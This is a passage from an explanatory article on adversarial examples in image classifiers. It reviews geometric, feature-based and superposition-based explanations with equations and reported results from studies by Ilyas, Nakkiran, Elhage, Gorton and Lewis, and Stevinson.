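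That is a large drop, but attacks work at still smaller distances. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a perturbation of 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 has an L2 norm of at most 1.7. The ellipsoid model shows that dimension matters, but it doesn't predict how close adversarial examples are.

The main test compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional class regions, although nobody had trained them for this. In the most robust networks, the dimension, measured by the participation ratio, was about 250, still far above that of real images. Samples from nearly all the regions looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional ones were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the class region rose from near zero to about 600.

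This last correlation is partly built into the method. Uniform noise has the same variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072. If a tiny change to the noise is enough for a network to classify it as a cat, the samples are still almost pure noise and their dimension must be high. The short distance and the high dimension then both reflect the fact that networks confidently classify noise, which Goodfellow and colleagues had reported in 2014. The link with robust accuracy doesn't have this problem, since robust accuracy is measured with separate attacks on real images. But a correlation can't show whether high dimension causes fragility or whether adversarial training changes both.

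The comparison with people is also uneven. People would still see a cat in a cat photograph with faint noise added in any direction, so the set of images they call cats is larger than the set of cat photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues also argue against the linear explanation, because it "struggles to explain" why iterative attacks do better than one-step attacks. That difference rules out a loss that is linear throughout the perturbation budget, but not a weaker version of the explanation in which near-linearity makes networks fragile and curvature makes them more so. One-step attacks already do great damage, and Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial examples even where an MNIST network is exactly linear. High-dimensional class regions aren't evidence against linearity either, because a linear classifier with two classes assigns half of the space to each, and each half has the full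 dimension of the space.

### Measuring the boundary directly

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, 2026) measured the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the direction in which the boundary is closest, then for the perpendicular direction in which it is closest, and so on up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary in random directions between these.

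The distance grew slowly and smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few directions. For ordinary networks, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction. Adversarial examples therefore fill large, continuous regions rather than small pockets, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued.

The same result shows that the boundary isn't simply flat. In a linear classifier with ten classes, at most nine independent directions affect the label, so apart from the limits on pixel values, an exact search of this kind would find no more than nine. The networks had at least 50, so their boundaries must bend around the image or consist of many pieces. Direct measurements also found that, at every boundary point tested, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others.

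Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. The flattening fits the earlier experiments in which penalizing curvature made networks more robust. It fits the dimpled manifold model less well, because Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dents and force the boundary into sharper turns. Those turns could still exist where Paiton and colleagues didn't measure, since they sampled the boundary next to test images and between pairs of them.

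## Explanations from the features a network learns

The geometric explanations describe how close the decision boundary is to an image, but not which patterns in the image the network uses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that classifiers rely partly on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label, and that an attacker reverses these patterns. The researchers were all at MIT and included Aleksander Mądry, whose group had introduced PGD training. They attribute much of the problem to the data rather than the network.

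### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

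$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\eta}\; y\, f(x+\eta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test even with $\gamma = 0$. On average, an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

The earlier example of $n$ weakly informative inputs, which average $3/\sqrt{n}$ in one class and $-3/\sqrt{n}$ in the other, shows how this can happen. The scaled sum of all the inputs is a very useful feature, with $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] = 0.95$. With $n = 3{,}072$, as on CIFAR-10, an attacker who can change each input by 0.1 reduces this value to −0.80. The sum is non-robust because many small changes add up, as the 2014 explanation says. But the definition covers any function of the image, linear or not.

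Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature, since both reduce the loss. Ilyas and colleagues analyse the resulting trade-off for two normally distributed classes with opposite means and the same covariance, for which the most accurate classifier is linear. Suppose one input averages 1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages 0.1 or −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 84% of the time, and its boundary is 1 unit from each class's mean. The best classifier uses both inputs and is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary is only 0.125 units from each mean. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on the second input.

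### Training on wrong labels

The main experiment tests whether ordinary adversarial perturbations contain useful features:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every cat into a deer.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
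5. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 0.5, which is a root-mean-square change of at most about 2.3 grey levels. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The table gives the new network's accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

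| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but stronger evidence. Every training image labelled "deer" shows a cat, so a network that learned from the visible content would call a cat a deer and get nearly every test image wrong. The new network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It can only have learned to do this from the perturbations, which must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of deer.

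The result with random targets is harder to interpret. A perturbation towards "deer" can also strengthen a visible, robust feature of deer very slightly, and a new network could learn from that. To measure this effect, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten features known to be robust. It was 23.5% accurate on the test images with random targets and 6.8% accurate with the fixed rule. Robust features therefore explain some of the success with random targets, but none of the success with the fixed rule. (Goh compares the 23.5% with an overall accuracy of 88%, which seems to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.)

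Another possibility is that the new network simply copies the old one. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) calls this distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. Wallace taught a network to classify MNIST digits by training it on pictures of clothing. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. If it copies the old network's features, those features must be useful, or the copy wouldn't classify new images correctly.

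### What the data contribute

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each image $x$, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it did to $x$. They gave the new image the label of $x$. Since the starting image was unrelated to that label, only the features used by the robust network should remain predictive. An ordinary network trained on these images was accurate and had some robustness to attack, even without adversarial training. A network trained on images made with an ordinary network instead was accurate but had almost no robustness.

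They conclude that vulnerability doesn't come from a particular type of model or training method, because the same method gives different results on different data. This conflicts with the 2014 claim that linearity is the primary cause. But linearity may still be how a small perturbation reverses non-robust features.

To explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, while Ilyas and colleagues argued that they learn similar non-robust features. On the second account, two models could share adversarial examples even if neither resembles a linear classifier. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. The better an architecture classified clean images after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's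 adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. The correlation rests on only five architectures, but it is what we would expect if models share non-robust features.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

The relabelling experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that don't. The attack targets one ResNet-18, $f$, and uses ten others, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, trained on the same CIFAR-10 images from different random starting weights. It minimizes

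$$J(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J(f_i, x, y),$$

where $t$ is the target class and $y$ the correct one. The perturbation therefore has to fool $f$ while the other ten networks continue to classify the image correctly.

Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the relabelling experiment, moving each image to the next class in the list. The L∞ budget was 8 grey levels and the L2 budget was 2.5.

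| Attack | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | Clean accuracy after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The new perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but hardly ever transferred to other networks. A network trained on images with these perturbations learned from the visible content and labeled 71% to 76% of the clean test images as the next class. Tramèr and colleagues had already found that the nearest adversarial examples often fail to transfer.

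Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each image is black or white all over, with pixel values of −1 or 1 plus a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 images, including those with wrong labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Overfitting causes the vulnerability here, as it did in Tanay and Griffin's unregularised SVMs, and linearity is irrelevant.

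The MIT group responded in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had claimed that as long as some do, fixing the flaws in a model won't be enough. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, because a new network trained on the ones that didn't transfer also learned nothing useful. This answers the objection well, but it concedes that the original paper's title was too sweeping.

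Another objection, from Nakkiran, is that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. The counterpart is the robust feature plus a term that is zero on every real image but large just beside it. A classifier that uses the counterpart is fragile because of how it behaves away from the data, as in the geometric explanations, and not because the data contain a fragile pattern. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but point out that the fixed-rule experiment excludes them. A perturbation would reverse only the added term, so a network trained on the relabelled images would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class.

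### Usefulness beyond supervised learning

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) set a stricter test, arguing that a truly useful feature should help a network learn by any method, not only by supervised learning, in which every training image has a label. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and trained networks on them in four ways: supervised learning; contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of the same image similar representations; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image; and diffusion, which removes noise. The last three methods don't use labels, so the researchers then trained a linear classifier on the representations those networks had learned.

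Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, supervised learning kept 88% of its accuracy with robust features and 65% with non-robust ones, while diffusion kept 86% and 14%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest figure among the four methods was 79% with robust features and 31% with non-robust ones. Adversarial examples made for a network trained by one method rarely fooled networks trained by another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for a particular way of learning.

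This limits what "useful" means but doesn't refute the relabelling experiment. A pattern that predicts the label of a new photograph is useful in the sense Ilyas and colleagues defined, even if it doesn't help a network fill in missing patches. The non-robust images also look like noise, so when a method learns by reconstructing them, most of its training may go toward reproducing the noise.

Li and colleagues' results on robustness are more damaging. Networks trained on the robust dataset showed limited robustness to L∞ perturbations under AutoAttack, and those trained without labels were largely non-robust. These results weaken the evidence that changing only the data can make an ordinary network robust, though Li and colleagues' argument does not involve linearity.

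### Superposition and interference

The way a network stores features can also make it fragile. Many interpretability researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions seemed as meaningful as single units. A layer with $m$ units has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can store more than $m$ features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

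Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. The input $x$ is a list of feature values, and the network compresses it into a shorter list, $h = Wx$, then tries to reconstruct it as

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

With five features and two dimensions, how the network stores the features depends on sparsity, the share of the time a feature is zero. If features are rarely zero, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the others. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in the shape of a pentagon.

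The overlap has a cost. Let feature $i$ have direction $v_i$, of length 1, and activation $a_i$. The network reads feature $j$ by taking the dot product of its direction with the layer's activations:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference, a false signal from other features. In the pentagon, a feature with activation 1 adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and subtracts 0.81 from each of the other two. A slightly negative bias $b$ and the ReLU can remove these false signals when only one feature is active. Sparse features are rarely active together, so interference usually causes little error.

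An attacker can activate many overlapping features together. Changing each activation by a small amount $\delta_i$ shifts the reading of feature $j$ by $\sum_i \delta_i (v_j \cdot v_i)$, and the attacker chooses the signs so that every term shifts the reading in the same direction. This sum has the same form as the dot product in the 2014 linearity explanation, with feature activations in place of pixels and overlaps in place of weights. Suppose a layer with 512 dimensions stores 5,000 features in random directions. Two features then typically overlap by about 0.04. Changing every activation by 0.01 shifts a reading by about 0.03 if the signs are random, and by about 1.8 if the attacker chooses the best signs.

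The superposition account therefore assumes that the network reads its features linearly. The features themselves can be highly nonlinear functions of the image, so the loss need not be linear in the pixels. A real attacker controls the pixels and has to find a small change to them that activates the right features.

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with perturbations whose L2 norm was 10% of an average input's. Gradient attacks often failed because most ReLUs were off, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature directly from $W^\top W$ and used the most harmful one. As the features became sparser and superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, $\lVert W \rVert_F^2 / m$, where $\lVert W \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights.

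A short calculation suggests why. If $n$ directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps of one direction with all $n$, including itself, add up to $n/m$. For the pentagon, the sum is $1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2 = 2.5$. Ignoring the ReLU, the worst perturbation of a given L2 norm shifts a reading $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far as it would without superposition, which multiplies the squared error by $n/m$.

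Superposition would also explain why robust networks are less accurate, since they would have to give up features. Adversarial examples would transfer between networks if networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and noted that other convincing explanations don't need it.

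### One hundred features in twenty dimensions

A correlation between superposition and vulnerability doesn't show that one causes the other, so Gorton and Lewis, who worked at the interpretability company Goodfire, tried to change each and observe the effect on the other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes their toy networks, which compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructed them. These networks don't classify anything, so an attack succeeds to the extent that it raises the reconstruction error.

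To vary superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active between 100% and 10% of the time. Their attack added a little noise, to get past inactive ReLUs, and then took one gradient step. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in test data should make networks with sparser features look more robust, because fewer ReLUs are active.

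To vary robustness, they trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and adversarial losses, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done in 2014. At the same sparsity, adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one pair of networks, average interference between features was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Many of the robust networks withstood attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of features probably matters as well as their number.

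The evidence from a real image classifier is indirect, because nobody can yet set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of candidate features while allowing only a few to be active at once. More superposition should make accurate reconstruction harder. They compared ImageNet networks adversarially trained with different L2 budgets, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

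This fits both the superposition account and that of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, fewer features remain to be reconstructed. The network then has less superposition, but it might have become robust because the dropped features were themselves fragile, not because they interfered with the others.

Gorton and Lewis also used the autoencoders to count active features. In the last stage of the ordinary ResNet-18, clean images activated 126 features on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. An attack that exploits interference should activate many features at once, and PGD evidently does. But other unusual inputs might also do this, so a comparison with random noise of the same size would be useful. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, but say their experiments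 establish only that it is one cause.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London went further and predicted the perturbation itself in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their toy network receives several pieces of evidence for each of $k$ classes and must output the class with the largest total. It first compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and then computes the logit of each class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h$. With fewer dimensions than classes, the class directions have to overlap. Because simple sums determine the correct class, the researchers can check that a perturbation hasn't changed it.

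They prove that the best L2 perturbation for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is proportional to

$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

Suppose there are three classes with one input each, and the network represents each class's input and computes its output using the same direction, which can differ between classes. Classes 1 and 2 have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If class 3 has direction (0.71, 0.71), the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the input for class 3 unchanged. If class 3 has direction (0.71, −0.71), the attack changes that input more than either of the others. Evidence for class 3 is irrelevant to whether class 1 or class 2 is right, but the network responds to it because the directions overlap.

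In networks with 6 to 90 classes and three classes per dimension, PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, compared with about zero for random directions. The toy network is exactly linear from input to logits, which partly explains this agreement. The prediction formula gives the gradient of the difference between two logits, so the attack is the L2 version of the 2014 attack. Superposition adds a reason why a linear network would give weight to irrelevant inputs.

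The table shows robust accuracy in the toy task with a budget of 0.2.

| Size of bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy falls steeply as more classes share the same space. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevinson and colleagues also report finding no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when the class directions were perpendicular. Like the SVM for half-black and half-white images, their classifier in that case is linear and has no adversarial examples.

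The formula also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the directions in two networks differ only by a rotation, the overlaps are the same, and so is the best attack. Correlations in the data determine how similarly the networks arrange their directions. With 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the overlaps in separately trained networks had a correlation of 0.17 when the inputs were independent and 0.88 when they had a shared correlation structure. As the arrangements became more alike, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%. In these linear networks, a shared arrangement means similar weights on the inputs, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer.

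### Vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained 12-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other image collections. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. The researchers inserted a bottleneck before the final layer, with 20% to 100% as many dimensions as there were classes. They report that successful attacks had the structure predicted from the overlaps between class directions. Networks without an inserted bottleneck also showed superposition, because weight decay alone confined the class directions to fewer dimensions.

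The earlier version describes a simpler experiment, in which the researchers froze a trained CIFAR-10 transformer and replaced its final layer with a bottleneck. Reducing the bottleneck from 10 dimensions to 2 lowered clean accuracy from 81% to 54%. Robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion, and attacks transferred better between networks. The same perturbations shifted the original transformer's logits in a similar pattern but didn't change its predicted labels, so the bottleneck seems to have amplified an existing sensitivity. Overlaps between classes in the last layer can't explain the source of that sensitivity, but interference in earlier layers might.

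Superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples in the toy task, but it isn't necessary. The earlier version shows this with a network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. The network represents the numbers as sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and these features are perpendicular, so they don't interfere. PGD still fooled it with a perturbation of L2 norm 0.17. The researchers also built an attack by hand from waves at the network's frequencies, which needed a norm of 0.22. None of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned different frequencies. This network was fragile because its calculation depended on precise values.

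### Width and depth

One objection to the superposition account was raised in online discussion of the 2022 toy models. A narrow layer has fewer dimensions, so it should need more superposition to hold the same information. If superposition makes networks fragile, deep and narrow networks should be less robust than shallow and wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022.

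The reply was that superposition depends on how many features a network stores relative to its number of units. If a deep network and a shallow one learn the same features with the same total number of units, there is no reason to expect more superposition in the deep one. The critic answered that each layer still has to carry the information about an image, so a layer with fewer units must pack more of it into each one.

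Whether that is right depends on how many features each layer has to represent. Ten layers of 100 units are more crowded than two layers of 500 if every layer represents all the features, but not if each feature occupies only a few layers. The toy experiments of Stevinson and colleagues don't resolve this, because they vary the width of a single bottleneck and not the depth of a network. A fair test would have to measure superposition in each layer of trained networks with different depths and widths, and sparse autoencoders measure it only indirectly.
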